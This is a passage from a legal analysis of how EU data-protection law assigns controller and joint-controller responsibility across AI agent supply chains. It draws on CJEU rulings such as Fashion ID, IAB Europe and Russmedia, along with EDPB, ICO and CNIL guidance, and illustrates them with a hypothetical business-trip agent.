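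De Hert and Bouchagiar welcome the word "decisive" because it brings the test closer to the statutory idea of determining. The shop had decided to install the button and was legally accountable for that decision. In their view, the CJEU had been looser in the two 2018 cases.

A deployer often makes the same kind of decision. When an employer switches on an agent that sends every prompt to an outside model provider, it knows, or could easily find out, that personal data will go to that provider. It does not need to know exactly which data each prompt will contain. The comparison is weaker for a tool that the agent finds during a run, because nobody installed that tool fully aware of what it would collect.

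### From mutual benefit to a shared purpose

The shop and Facebook obviously wanted different things. The shop wanted publicity, since a visitor who clicked the button would make its clothes more visible on Facebook. Facebook wanted data it could use commercially. The CJEU nevertheless found that they determined the purposes of the transmission jointly, and it got there in three steps (paragraphs 80 and 81):

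1. The shop agreed, at least implicitly, to the collection and transmission in order to get the publicity.
2. Facebook's use of the data was what it received in return.
3. The transmission therefore served the economic interests of both companies.

The last step, from shared interests to jointly determined purposes, is the weakest, because almost every contract benefits both sides. A payroll company profits from processing salaries, but the EDPB treats it as a processor. Facebook differs because it benefited from using the data, whereas the payroll company benefits from its fee.

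The EDPB's guidelines draw the same distinction. Mutual benefit can indicate joint control but does not establish it, and a firm that is paid for its services and has no purpose of its own is a processor. An agent's model provider that charges a flat fee and keeps prompts only to deliver the service looks like the payroll company. If the provider offers the employer a discount for permission to train on the prompts, the employer is giving data in exchange for a benefit, much as websites did with the Like button.

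The EDPB also explains that parties can act jointly by taking a common decision. They can do so without meeting if they take "converging decisions", which complement each other and are both necessary for the processing to take place. Each decision must have a tangible impact on the purposes and means. A useful sign is that the processing would be impossible without both parties' participation, so that their contributions are inseparable. The Like button is a good example, because no data would have moved if Facebook had not written it or the shop had not installed it. The CJEU adopted the concept of converging decisions in 2023, in a case about a Lithuanian health app (C-683/21).

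The EDPB says that the decisions must converge on the purposes and means of the processing, and not merely on other aspects of the parties' business relationship. Without this limit, the test would be easy to apply too widely, because an agent's run also depends on many decisions unrelated to why anyone processes the data, such as a cloud company's decision to supply the servers.

### Where joint control stops

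Joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility. All three joint-control judgments say, in nearly the same words, that the parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so a court has to assess each one's responsibility in light of all the circumstances (paragraph 43 of *Wirtschaftsakademie*, 66 of *Jehovan todistajat* and 70 of *Fashion ID*). Woods pointed out that the first judgment did not explain the consequences for regulators or controllers.

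In *Fashion ID*, the CJEU held that a party is a joint controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine. Processing can consist of one or several operations, each at a different stage (paragraph 72), and a party is not a controller for earlier or later operations in the chain "for which that person does not determine either the purposes or the means" (paragraph 74). The shop was therefore a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and transmitting them to Facebook. The court wrote that it seemed "impossible" that the shop determined what Facebook did with the data afterwards (paragraph 76).

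The shop's duties had the same limit. It had to inform visitors about the collection and transmission of their data and obtain any consent needed for them, but it had neither duty for Facebook's later processing (paragraphs 101 to 105). The shop itself had to obtain that consent because a visit to its site started the processing, and consent given only to Facebook would have come too late (paragraph 102). If the two companies relied on legitimate interests instead, each needed its own (paragraph 96).

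The wording of paragraph 74 does not cover a party that determines the means of a later step but not its purpose. Its first sentence makes a party a joint controller if it helps to determine both the purposes and the means, and its second excludes a party that determines neither. In the EDPB's view, a party that determines only the means is not a controller, because a controller must decide both. This case is likely to arise in practice with agents, since a company that designs an agent's memory may largely determine how the agent stores data without having any use for that data.

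### The limit applied to an agent's chain

The chain in *Fashion ID* was short and the same on every visit. An agent's chain is longer and can change from run to run, but the method still works for its individual links. Suppose the employer is a controller for arranging the Lisbon trip:

| Link | Operation the employer helps to determine | Operation that normally falls outside its control |
|---|---|---|
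| Model call | Sending the calendar entry and the request to the model provider | The provider's earlier training of the model |
| Tool call | Sending the employee's name and passport number to the airline | The airline's own passenger records |
| Memory write | Storing her seat and meal for future trips | The vendor's use of stored memories to develop another product |
| Provider log | Sending the data that end up in the log | Training the provider's next model on the log |

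The employer chose to use the agent for its own business, and the transfers in the first column would not have happened otherwise, so the employer has a controller's duties for them. The operations in the last column serve other companies' purposes. If the model provider alone decides to train on the log, it needs its own legal basis for the training and can't rely on the employer's.

If the employer accepts the discount for training data, it has arguably helped to determine why the provider keeps those prompts. When it agreed to send them, it was in the same position as the shop in *Fashion ID*, so it is probably a joint controller for the collection and transmission that serve the training. Under paragraph 76, it would still not be a controller for the training itself unless it also helped to decide how and why that took place. Under *Fashion ID*, the employer therefore has a duty to explain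 that the data will go to a company that wants them for training, but it is not responsible for everything the next model does.

A single log entry can also belong to two operations. The provider may store a prompt for thirty days to investigate faults and select training examples from the same file. For the controller test, it is better to treat the storage as two operations, even if an engineer would see one event, because the reasons differ and the use for training could continue if the fault investigation ended.

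Agents also make it harder to separate "earlier" from "later" operations. Data passed from the shop to Facebook and did not come back. With an agent, the employer's data go to the model provider, the model returns a plan, and the software uses the plan to fetch more of the employer's data. The provider's model has strongly influenced that second collection. Whether the provider is a controller for it depends on the second part of the test, which is whether the influence served the provider's own purposes. A provider that earns nothing from the calendar beyond its usual fee has no obvious purpose of its own for opening it.

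### Does joint control have a boundary?

Critics complain that the test covers nearly everyone. SCL's *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* (2018) mentions an "Oprah effect", in which anyone who touches data becomes a controller, but adds that the CJEU's position is more nuanced.

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Michal Bobek's opinion in *Fashion ID*. Bobek was the Advocate General, a member of the court who gives the judges a non-binding opinion before they decide. He wrote that "making everyone responsible means that no-one will in fact be responsible", because the party with actual control can hide behind the others. He also asked whether a company that supplies internet access, or even electricity, would be a joint controller if making the processing possible were enough.

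De Hert and Bouchagiar share part of this worry. They argue that counting every marginal influence would create a "jigsaw puzzle of tiny responsibilities" and make it harder to hold anyone to account. In the Lisbon trip example, a client employee who wants to know why an agent had her name could write to the employer, the vendor and the model provider, and each could refer her to the other two.

Jeroen Terstegge, a critic of the GDPR whose 2020 article De Hert and Bouchagiar discuss, would abolish joint control. He thinks each company in a chain should answer only for its own part. A website owner would be responsible for the decision to let Facebook collect data, and Facebook for processing the data fairly and securely afterwards. This is simpler, but an injured person could no longer claim her entire loss from any one of the responsible parties. She would have to work out which part of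 the chain had failed, which is difficult even for the company that runs the agent.

One reply to the complaint is the reason the ULD's commissioner, Marit Hansen, gave for welcoming the fan page ruling in a ULD statement (2018): "there must not be gaps in responsibility". That explains why the definition is broad but does not limit it. The better reply is that the test already contains limits. The electricity company has influence because it could switch off the power, but it has no purpose for the data. The CJEU also said in the fan page case that merely using Facebook was not enough. It took the operation-by-operation limit from point 101 of Bobek's own Opinion.

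The test therefore depends mostly on the words "for his own purposes". They easily exclude the electricity company, but they would exclude far fewer companies if any commercial advantage counted as a purpose. The boundary is therefore only as clear as the distinction between profiting from the data and profiting from a fee. Many AI companies do both, for example by charging for a service and studying its logs to improve it.

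### Losing sight of the whole

Some scholars have worried that the operation-by-operation limit, by splitting processing into phases, can obscure what the processing does as a whole. They include René Mahieu and Joris van Hoboken, who described *Fashion ID* as introducing a "phase-oriented approach". Sending one visitor's IP address to fetch a button seems harmless because the risk to visitors comes from what Facebook can learn by combining millions of such transmissions. If the shop weighs its interest in publicity only against the transmission, nobody has to weigh that interest against the profiling that the transmission makes possible.

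De Hert and Bouchagiar go further and say that the judgment lets Facebook escape liability even for the collection and transmission, because only the shop determined those operations. This reading is hard to accept because the CJEU found that both companies determined them (paragraphs 79 to 81) and required each to have its own legitimate interest. It also described the duty to inform as falling "also" on the shop, which implies that Facebook had one too. Facebook did not have to ask for consent beforehand, but it was still responsible for both operations.

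Splitting is a more serious worry for agents because they take so many small steps. In the Lisbon example, the agent opened a colleague's calendar, compared two sets of dates and sent a message. A lawyer could probably find an innocent description for each step, but together they amount to software working out where one employee will be and telling him about another's movements.

According to the EDPB, operations in a chain may appear disconnected at the "micro-level" because each has a different purpose. One then has to check whether, at the "macro-level", they form a "set of operations" that pursues a joint purpose using jointly defined means. The law's definition of processing supports this approach because it covers "any operation or set of operations", and the CJEU used the same phrase when it stated the limit in *Fashion ID* (paragraph 85).

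Two examples in the EDPB's guidelines show how companies can become joint controllers by making important decisions together, even if the customer's experience stays the same. In the first, a travel agency sends its customers' details to an airline and a hotel chain to book a package holiday. Each company uses the details for its own part of the booking, so the three are separate controllers. In the second, the same companies set up a shared website to sell packages, and together decide which data to store, how to confirm bookings and who has access. They are joint controllers for the website, but each remains the sole controller for its other work.

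The agent's booking looks more like the first example. The airline and the hotel did not help decide how the employer's agent would work, even if their software exchanged many messages with it. But the employer cannot use that to treat the steps in its own part of the chain as separate. It used the agent to arrange the whole trip, so considering the calendar search, the model calls and the memory writes together reflects its decision more accurately.

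There is no settled rule for how large a set of operations to assess together. Assessing small operations separately helps keep the shop from answering for all of Facebook's advertising, while assessing large sets helps keep a company from hiding a serious intrusion among harmless steps. The EDPB's criterion is a joint purpose, so the result again depends on how broadly the purpose is described. If the purpose is "arranging business travel", the message to the colleague might belong to the set, and the employer would be the controller for it. If the purpose is "getting this employee to Lisbon", the message looks like a separate operation, and someone still has to show who determined its purpose.

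## Setting the rules under which others process data

Long before anyone planned the Lisbon trip, the vendor had written the agent's standing instructions and chosen its tools, and the model provider had set conditions for using the model. The agent was following these rules when it told a colleague about the trip, but neither the vendor nor the provider decided to send that message. The CJEU has ruled on two parties in a similar position, an advertising association and a classified advertisements website, which both set the rules for processing personal data and left the individual acts to others.

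### A standard for recording consent

When someone opens a web page, software can auction the advertising space on it before the page has finished loading. The industry calls this real-time bidding. The bidders receive data about the visitor, often on the basis of consent that she gave in a pop-up window. IAB Europe, a non-profit association for the digital advertising industry, developed the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) so that websites and advertising companies could record and read that consent in the same way. It works roughly like this:

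1. The pop-up asks the visitor which uses of her data she accepts, and by which companies.
2. The software behind the pop-up encodes her answers as a string of characters, the TC String.
3. The advertising companies read the string to find out what they may do with her data.
4. They bid for the space, and the winner shows her an advertisement.

IAB Europe wrote the rules for the TC String but did not run the pop-ups or bid in the auctions. In 2022, the Belgian data-protection authority treated it as a controller and fined it €250,000. DLA Piper's *CJEU ruling clarifies data protection and e-privacy issues* (2024) explains that the association appealed. According to IAB Europe's timeline of the case, the Market Court in Brussels asked the CJEU whether the string was personal data and whether the association was a joint controller, both for the strings and for later uses such as digital advertising.

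In *IAB Europe* (C-604/22, 2024), the CJEU held that the string was personal data. SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data* reports that the court did so because the string, combined with an identifier such as an IP address, can help to build a profile of the visitor and identify her.

The CJEU applied its test for joint control, which is whether a party influences the processing of data for its own purposes. The association's purpose was to promote and enable its members' trade in advertising space. Its influence came from its rules, which, as the law firm Ashurst points out, members had to accept in order to join. The rules set out in detail how to collect a visitor's preferences, turn them into a string, store it and pass it on. The association could suspend a member that broke them. Although it had no direct access to the data, it could still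 be a joint controller with its members. The CJEU left the Belgian court to check the facts.

The CJEU held that the association's joint control did not automatically extend to what members and others later did with the preferences, such as targeting advertisements. This applied the operation-by-operation limit from *Fashion ID* to a party that writes rules. The association could still be a controller for the targeting if someone proved that it had also influenced the purposes and means of that step.

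On 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the Belgian authority's decision for procedural errors, then ruled on the substance itself. It found that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the processing of users' preferences in the TC String, and it upheld the €250,000 fine. But it rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also a controller for processing that took place entirely under OpenRTB, the technical protocol for the auctions.

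IAB Europe wanted the auctions to continue, so it had an interest in the later processing, but it did not control how companies carried it out. An agent vendor, by contrast, often has a great deal of influence over how an agent handles a calendar but no obvious reason of its own to open one.

### An advertisement the website had not read

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads website owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A higher court then found for Russmedia, holding that it had merely hosted the advertisement, and she appealed again.

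The last court asked the CJEU about Russmedia's duties. In *Russmedia Digital and Inform Media Press* (C-492/23, 2025), the CJEU's Grand Chamber accepted that the company had no actual influence over the content of the advertisement and did not know it was false and harmful (paragraph 55). The anonymous advertiser was a controller because it had mainly determined the purposes and means of the processing (paragraph 64), but Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser.

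The CJEU relied heavily on the website's terms of use for its finding about purposes. A marketplace operator can have its own purpose if it publishes the data for its own commercial or advertising reasons, and not just to serve the advertiser (paragraph 66). In its terms, Russmedia had reserved the right to distribute, reproduce, modify and translate what users posted, to transfer it to partners, and to delete it at any time without a valid reason. The CJEU concluded that Russmedia was not publishing the data solely on the advertisers' behalf (paragraph 67).

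The finding about means concerned how the website worked. Russmedia had made the marketplace available to the advertiser (paragraph 70), and the internet could see the advertisement only because of it (paragraph 65). An operator helps to determine the essential means of publication when it does any of the following (paragraph 72):

- sets the parameters for distributing advertisements according to the intended audience
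- decides how they look or how long they stay up
- chooses the headings that organise them
- organises the classification that determines how they are distributed.

People who design agents make comparable choices when they decide which services the agent can contact, how long its memory lasts and which results it considers first. They can decide all of this without knowing anything about the people whose data the agent will process.

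### Two descriptions of the purpose

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had proposed a different answer in February 2025. According to LexBlog's summary of his Opinion, the advertiser alone determined the purpose of the advertisement, because Russmedia did not know why the advertiser would post it. Russmedia was therefore a processor for the data in advertisements and a controller only for data about the advertisers, such as account details. Euronews (2025) reported that, on this view, the operator had to protect the data in advertisements but did not need to check the advertisements systematically before publishing them.

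The CJEU agreed that Russmedia had no part in the advertiser's aim of harming the woman. But it found that the company had helped to determine another purpose, which was to make the data accessible to internet users in order to exploit the publication. Allowing anonymous advertisements had also made it easier to publish such data without consent (paragraph 69). The CJEU added that excluding an operator from the definition of a controller merely because it had not written the content would undermine the protection that the broad definition is meant to provide (paragraph 74).

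Szpunar and the judges disagreed mostly about how to describe the purpose. Szpunar asked why someone posted this advertisement, which only the advertiser knew. The judges asked why the website published advertisements at all, which Russmedia could answer for itself. Both questions are reasonable, and nothing in the facts shows which is right, as with the chain of aims behind the Lisbon trip.

Szpunar's question relates more directly to the harm, since the woman suffered because of what the advertiser wanted. But his conclusion that Russmedia was a processor is hard to accept, because a processor works on the controller's instructions. Russmedia wrote the terms, could delete or reuse an advertisement without asking the advertiser, and did not know who the advertiser was.

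Whether an agent's action has a human purpose behind it can depend on whether one looks at the single step or at the general use of the software. Perhaps no human ever had a reason for the agent to open a particular colleague's calendar, but the employer uses software that searches calendars because it wants to arrange business travel. The CJEU's approach makes it easier to find a controller for a step that nobody foresaw, although, as in *Jehovan todistajat*, the purpose may be too vague to make the step lawful.

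### Whether one factor is enough

A company that wants to avoid Russmedia's position needs to know which of these facts mattered. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025), Woods finds it unclear how many must be present, but notes that the CJEU seems to list them as alternatives, which suggests that any one would be enough.

That is probably right for the choices about distribution, because paragraph 72 joins them with "or". But the test as a whole also requires a company to have a purpose of its own, as paragraph 66 repeats, so a company that chooses the headings and the duration without such a purpose is not a controller.

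Russmedia's terms of use showed that it had a commercial purpose (paragraph 67) and could also indicate that it had decisive influence over the processing (paragraph 73). Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, thinks it uncertain how far the result depended on the clause giving Russmedia such broad rights over users' content. She suggests that platforms with more limited rights might not be joint controllers. The law firm Reed Smith makes the same point. But the CJEU presented commercial publication as one example of an operator's own purpose, so deleting the clause would not necessarily help a website that still made money from what its users posted.

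*Judicial De-Simplification* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) makes the sharper criticism that both the Romanian court and the CJEU kept returning to a "probably innocuous clause", even though the controller test is supposed to depend on facts rather than contracts. It argues that this created the impression, unsupported by evidence, that Russmedia was involved in copying the advertisement to other websites. The Romanian court had indeed not established whether Russmedia had passed the advertisement on (paragraph 108).

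This criticism is fair about the copying. The finding about the original publication is more secure, because Russmedia's business was to attract and publish advertisements whether or not it used its wider rights. It would be more troubling if an unused right were enough to make a company a controller without such a business, because an agent vendor could then become one through a boilerplate clause in its terms.

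### Duties before publication

Once Russmedia was a controller, its ignorance of the advertisement did not help it much. FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency, reproduces the ruling in English. Before publishing advertisements, the operator has to:

1. identify those that contain sensitive data, such as data about someone's sex life or health
2. verify whether the advertiser is the person whose sensitive data appear in the advertisement
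3. refuse to publish if not, unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another exception in Article 9(2) applies.

The operator must also take appropriate security measures to prevent others from copying such advertisements and unlawfully publishing them elsewhere. It can't use the e-Commerce Directive's liability exemptions for hosting companies to avoid these duties.

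The operator must identify sensitive advertisements because it knows, or ought to know, that users may generally post them (paragraph 97), even if it does not know about a particular one. The CJEU based this duty on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into the processing when they determine its means, before any data arrive. It supported the identity check partly with points from Szpunar's Opinion (paragraphs 103 and 104). It also observed that joint controllers cannot divide their responsibilities, as Article 26 requires, if one of them is anonymous to the other (paragraph 101).

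This reasoning would be demanding for an agent designer that is also a controller. A vendor knows that calendars often contain medical appointments, even if it has never seen a particular customer's calendar. If it were a joint controller for the search, it would probably have to design the agent to recognise such entries and skip them unless an exception applied. Article 25 puts this duty only on controllers, so a vendor that counts as a processor does not have it, even if it wrote the same software.

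### How far the ruling reaches

Many commentators think the CJEU went too far. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, argues that the GDPR may eclipse important parts of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and that platforms will have an incentive to remove far more lawful expression. Korpisaari describes a paradox in which websites must collect more data about their users' identities to protect other people's privacy, which would make it harder, for example, to seek advice anonymously about an illness. Bird & Bird, in *CJEU's Russmedia decision*, questions whether the duties are proportionate and feasible for small companies and for platforms with many advertisements.

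LexBlog argues that the ruling should be confined to its facts. The case involved sensitive data, a serious invasion of privacy, anonymous advertisers and terms of use that gave Russmedia broad rights over what users posted. Other marketplaces work differently, and most advertisements contain no sensitive data. The Digital Services Act has also replaced the liability rules that applied in 2018, and its wording differs in places. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, accept that the case may be unique to its facts but see little in the reasoning to stop it from applying to ordinary posts on all platforms.

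The narrow reading is more convincing for the duties than for the definition of a controller. The CJEU relied on the sensitivity of the data to explain why Russmedia had to screen advertisements and check identities (paragraphs 90 to 97), but not to explain why it was a controller (paragraphs 64 to 75). An operator with the same terms and settings would presumably be a controller even for an advertisement containing only someone's name and a description of a second-hand bicycle, though it would have less to do before publishing it.

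LexBlog also objects that the CJEU did not clearly separate what the advertiser did from what Russmedia did afterwards for its own purposes. This is a reasonable complaint about the advertisement's publication, which the judgment treats as one operation, but the judgment does treat later transfers separately. If Russmedia had passed the advertisement to other websites under agreements with them, that would have been a new operation, and Russmedia would in principle have been its sole controller (paragraphs 109 to 111).

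The parts of the ruling that depend least on its facts are therefore the most useful for agents: ignorance of a particular act is no defence, and a general commercial purpose can be enough. How much this matters depends on the kind of rule and on what whoever sets it gains from the processing.

### A model provider's usage policy

A usage policy prohibits certain uses of a model, such as stalking someone or running an illegal surveillance system. Like the TCF, it is binding, because the provider can close the account of a customer who breaks it. But the TCF specified how companies should create, store and share a particular piece of personal data, whereas a usage policy lets customers decide what to do within its limits. The policy does not cause the employer's agent to open a calendar, and it barely affects how the agent does so.

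A usage policy alone is unlikely to make a provider a controller for what its customers do. The provider's reasons for the policy, including preventing harm and avoiding lawsuits, are reasons to stop certain processing. They do not give the provider a purpose for the calendar search, which the policy permits and the provider may know nothing about.

The answer can change if the same conditions let the provider use customers' prompts to develop its models. After *Russmedia*, such a clause is evidence that the provider has a purpose of its own. But the company in that case exploited the same publication that harmed the woman, and the equivalent operation for a model provider is receiving and keeping the prompt. *IAB Europe* suggests that an interest in other people's processing is not enough to make a company a controller without influence over it. If it were enough, the provider would be a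 controller for nearly everything its customers' agents fetched, since even the calendar search produces more material for prompts.

(Providers also publish documents on how their models should behave, which can shape an agent's choices much more directly than a list of prohibited uses.)

### A vendor's default system prompt

A default system prompt is closer to the TCF because it tells the agent what to do. It can fix the type of data, the recipients and the storage period, which are all essential means. The vendor writes it once, and it then affects every customer who leaves it unchanged. Whether the vendor has its own purpose can vary from one line to the next, as in these invented examples for a travel agent:

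| Default instruction | What it fixes | Does the vendor have its own purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the traveller's calendar before suggesting flights | Type of data | Probably not, if it earns only its fee |
| Keep travel preferences for two years | Storage period | Only if the vendor also uses the preferences itself |
| Offer hotels from the partner list first | Recipients | Yes, if the partners pay the vendor |
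| Send failed bookings to the vendor for product development | Type of data and recipients | Yes |

If the employer can both read and change the prompt, it can approve the instructions in the way the EDPB expects of a customer that buys a ready-made service. If the vendor hides the prompt or prevents changes, its influence looks more like IAB Europe's. But a vendor with a locked prompt and no interest in the data beyond its fee would still lack a purpose of its own, which is part of what the CJEU requires of a controller, even though it had made choices that the EDPB reserves for controllers.

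In *IAB Europe*, the association's purpose was to help its members do business. If a vendor's wish to make its agent useful to customers also counted, almost every software company would be a controller, including the payroll company that the EDPB treats as a processor. It is better to distinguish IAB Europe, which acted for a whole industry and wanted the consent records to exist so that the industry could keep trading, from the payroll company, which processes salaries because an employer hired it to. A vendor that sells an AI travel agent for a flat fee seems closer to the payroll company, but the CJEU has not explained exactly where the difference lies.

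### A catalogue of tools

A tool catalogue lists the services an agent can call, what each one does and what information it needs. If the only flight-booking tool requires a passport number, the agent has to supply one to book a flight. If the catalogue contains no tool for reading medical files, the agent can't normally open them. The person who compiles the catalogue therefore decides in advance much of what the agent can do with personal data. This is often more effective than giving written instructions, which a model may misread.

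Of the three kinds of rule, a catalogue is the most like the choices in paragraph 72 of *Russmedia*, because it sets the possible recipients, organises them under headings and may rank them. An employer can also shorten the catalogue as a safeguard, to limit the essential means. Shortening it does not change the employer's status, since the employer is already the controller for the trip.

A vendor that compiles the catalogue may have no purpose beyond making its product work safely. It acquires a further purpose if it takes a commission on each booking. The commission depends on the agent sending the traveller's details to a listed airline, so the vendor profits from that disclosure as well as from selling the software. This looks like the commercial purpose in *Russmedia*, and the vendor is probably a joint controller for the disclosure even if it never learns who travelled.

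### No advertiser behind the act

Suppose the catalogue includes a messaging tool and the agent uses it to send the employee's flight times to the colleague. Under *Russmedia*, the vendor cannot escape responsibility merely because it did not foresee the message. But in that case, the person who posted the harmful advertisement was already a controller, and the CJEU considered whether the website was one too. In *IAB Europe*, members created and used the strings. Here, the employee never asked for the message, and the software that composed it cannot be a controller.

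The rule-setter can therefore be responsible only if it has a purpose of its own. If the vendor uses messages to colleagues to advertise its product, that purpose may well cover the message about Lisbon, although nobody at the vendor intended to send it. If the vendor included the tool only because customers expected one, neither judgment makes it a controller, and one must look elsewhere for the message's purpose.

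## Model providers and fine-tuners

A model produced the idea of messaging the colleague, so the company that trained it is an obvious candidate for having set the purpose. In the Lisbon example, that company processed personal data in at least three ways: it trained the model on text about real people, ran the model on the employee's calendar entry, and kept a log that it might later want to use for itself. It had a different reason for each, so its status can differ from one to the next.

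### Training the model

The controller is easy to identify at the training stage. The CNIL, the French data-protection authority, treats a company as a controller if it starts the development of an AI system and builds the training dataset from data it selected on its own account. In one of its examples, a chatbot provider trains a language model on public data from the internet. The provider decides the purpose, which is to offer a chatbot, and decides the essential means by selecting the data.

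Providers often obtain this data by scraping, which means copying web pages in bulk with software, and they may pay someone else to do it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for consultation until 30 October, covers this arrangement. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), a trade news report, summarises how the draft assigns roles. A scraper that follows the developer's documented instructions on sources and categories is generally a processor. If the developer instead buys a dataset that the scraper has already collected, the two companies are separate controllers, and the scraper is in principle not responsible for the developer's reuse. They are joint controllers if they jointly decide to develop a model and jointly set the collection criteria, even when one does all the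 scraping and the other all the training.

The law firm Sidley's summary in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) mentions only the agreement on criteria. The two companies' joint decision to develop the model seems just as important, because it gives them a common purpose.

A scraping "spider" starts from a short list of addresses and follows links with no fixed boundary, so the developer may have little idea what personal data it has collected. It is the closest example in the guidelines to an agent that chooses its own sources. The EDPB treats the developer's ignorance as a risk the controller must manage, not as a reason to doubt that there is a controller. But a spider usually works for one developer with one aim, so the example does not help to decide which of several parties behind an agent is the controller.

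Providers have more difficulty stating the purpose of training when they don't know how customers will use the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the EDPB recommends that these developers refer to the objective of development, such as commercial use or scientific research. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answered the Irish authority's questions about AI models, the EDPB wanted authorities to expect some detail, which could include the type of model, its expected functions, and whether the developer plans to sell it. "Developing a commercial model that can operate office software" would be a reasonable start. It explains why the provider collected the training data, but not why an agent later opened someone's calendar.

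The EDPB found that personal data used in training can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even if nobody designed the model to reproduce the data. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from it, or obtain it through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used. If operating a model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, but it does apply to any personal data that customers then feed into the model. A single run of an agent can therefore involve personal data about both the people in the calendar and the people whose data remains in the model.

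If the model is not anonymous, a company that acquires a copy and processes the data in it is a controller for that processing. The EDPB told authorities to consider whether the company checked that the developer trained the model lawfully, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement.

### Running the model for a customer

There is much less agreement about the provider's role when the employer's agent sends it the calendar entry. In the opinion, the EDPB did not give the provider a fixed role. It said that development and deployment may involve successive or joint controllers, that the parties should assess their roles before the processing starts, and that authorities should look at each case. Further guidance was due at the end of 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and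 Digital Council* reports that the CNIL was expecting joint guidelines from the EDPB and the European Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In the exploratory note the firm describes, the CNIL and the French AI council warned that interactions among many agents make it hard for people to know whom to turn to.

The ICO has taken a firmer position under UK law. It thinks developers of "closed-access" models, which customers can use but not inspect or fundamentally modify, are unlikely to be mere processors when a customer deploys the model. It reasons that the developer has already chosen the training data, architecture and safeguards, and that these choices partly determine how the model will process data later. A customer that can neither understand nor change them may lack meaningful control over some of the processing.

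The ICO published the results of its consultation in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* and kept its position. It received only 16 responses, and five of the seven respondents who used its survey agreed with its analysis. Developers accepted that they were controllers for training but not for what customers did afterwards. Technology companies and trade bodies argued that a developer has too little influence over deployment to be a controller, and that customers usually have entirely separate purposes. One company added that joint control creates confusion and said it preferred clear contracts.

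Most of the ICO's argument concerns the means, and it is right that training fixes much of the "how". In the EU, however, the provider would also need a purpose of its own. The ICO considers joint control more likely where both parties have "shared objectives or influence" during deployment, but influence alone would not meet the CJEU's test. In the ICO's own example, a law firm uses a model to summarise legal documents. The firm decides why it wants the summaries, and a provider that earns only a fee has no separate reason to want them.

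The ICO points out that language models often behave in ways their developers did not plan, and that developers may be unable to guarantee a model's behaviour. This helps to show that the customer lacks control, but it also weakens the claim that the developer determined what the model did, so perhaps neither of them controlled it.

The CNIL's guidance could also make hosted providers look more like controllers than they are. It counts the hardware, software and security of the processing among the essential means, so almost every cloud service would help to determine them. The EDPB lets the processor choose the software and the details of security. This is the common EU position, and it fits the EDPB's own payroll and cloud-storage examples better.

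So a provider that runs the model for a fee, and does nothing else with the prompts, is probably a processor for the Lisbon trip. The ICO accepts that a developer may be a processor if it gives the customer enough information to verify compliance. If it gives too little, the more natural consequence in EU law is that the customer, here the employer, has breached Article 28(1), which allows it to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The employer would then have a reason to choose another provider, but the first provider would still have no purpose of its own for reading the calendar.

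### Using customers' data for the provider's own ends

Once the provider uses the log for its own purposes, it is a controller for that processing. Some respondents told the ICO that developers could remain processors when they use customers' data to improve their own models, because the customers benefit from better models. The ICO rejected this. A benefit to the customers does not make them the only controller.

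The ICO also says that a developer that has fine-tuned a model as a customer's processor cannot train its general model on what people later type into the fine-tuned one, because this is outside the customer's instructions, unless the customer agrees to pass on the data. Each company then acts as a separate controller.

Security and abuse monitoring are less clear, partly because the same software can do both. If the provider checks its logs for signs that an intruder has stolen the employer's prompts, it is protecting the employer's data, as the GDPR requires processors to do. But if it screens the prompts to find out whether the employer is using the model to stalk people, it is hard to say that it does so on the employer's behalf, because an employer misusing the model would be unlikely to instruct the provider to look for that misuse.

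OpenAI took the other view in its *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), since replaced. It agreed to process customers' data only on their behalf to provide and support its services, and included "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" in that purpose. This view has some merit, because a business customer may want help spotting an employee who misuses its account, and every customer has an interest in a service that abusers do not overload.

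The cancellation test helps to separate the customer's purposes from the provider's own. Suppose the employer asks the provider to stop screening its prompts, or closes its account. If the provider would stop and delete the results, the screening was probably part of the customer's service. If it would refuse because it needs the results to enforce its usage policy or protect the public, it is pursuing its own purpose, whatever the contract says.

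Being a controller would not make the monitoring unlawful. The EDPB's opinion lists detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection among the interests that may be legitimate in this context. But the provider would have to show that the monitoring was necessary and weigh it against the interests of the people whose data is in the prompts. It would also have to inform those people, who in the Lisbon example include the client's staff, or rely on an exception.

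### What the providers' contracts provide

OpenAI's standard terms for business customers, the *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), make the customer the controller and OpenAI the processor. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026. The customer gives OpenAI a general authorisation to use listed sub-processors, and OpenAI notifies the customer of changes to the list. The customer can audit OpenAI at most once a year, and where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead.

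Such clauses are common in cloud contracts, and the GDPR allows a general authorisation. But they make it harder to satisfy the ICO, which calls a developer a processor only if the customer can verify its compliance. A summary might be enough for a payroll service that follows the same steps each month, but it is less helpful for finding out why a model opened a particular file.

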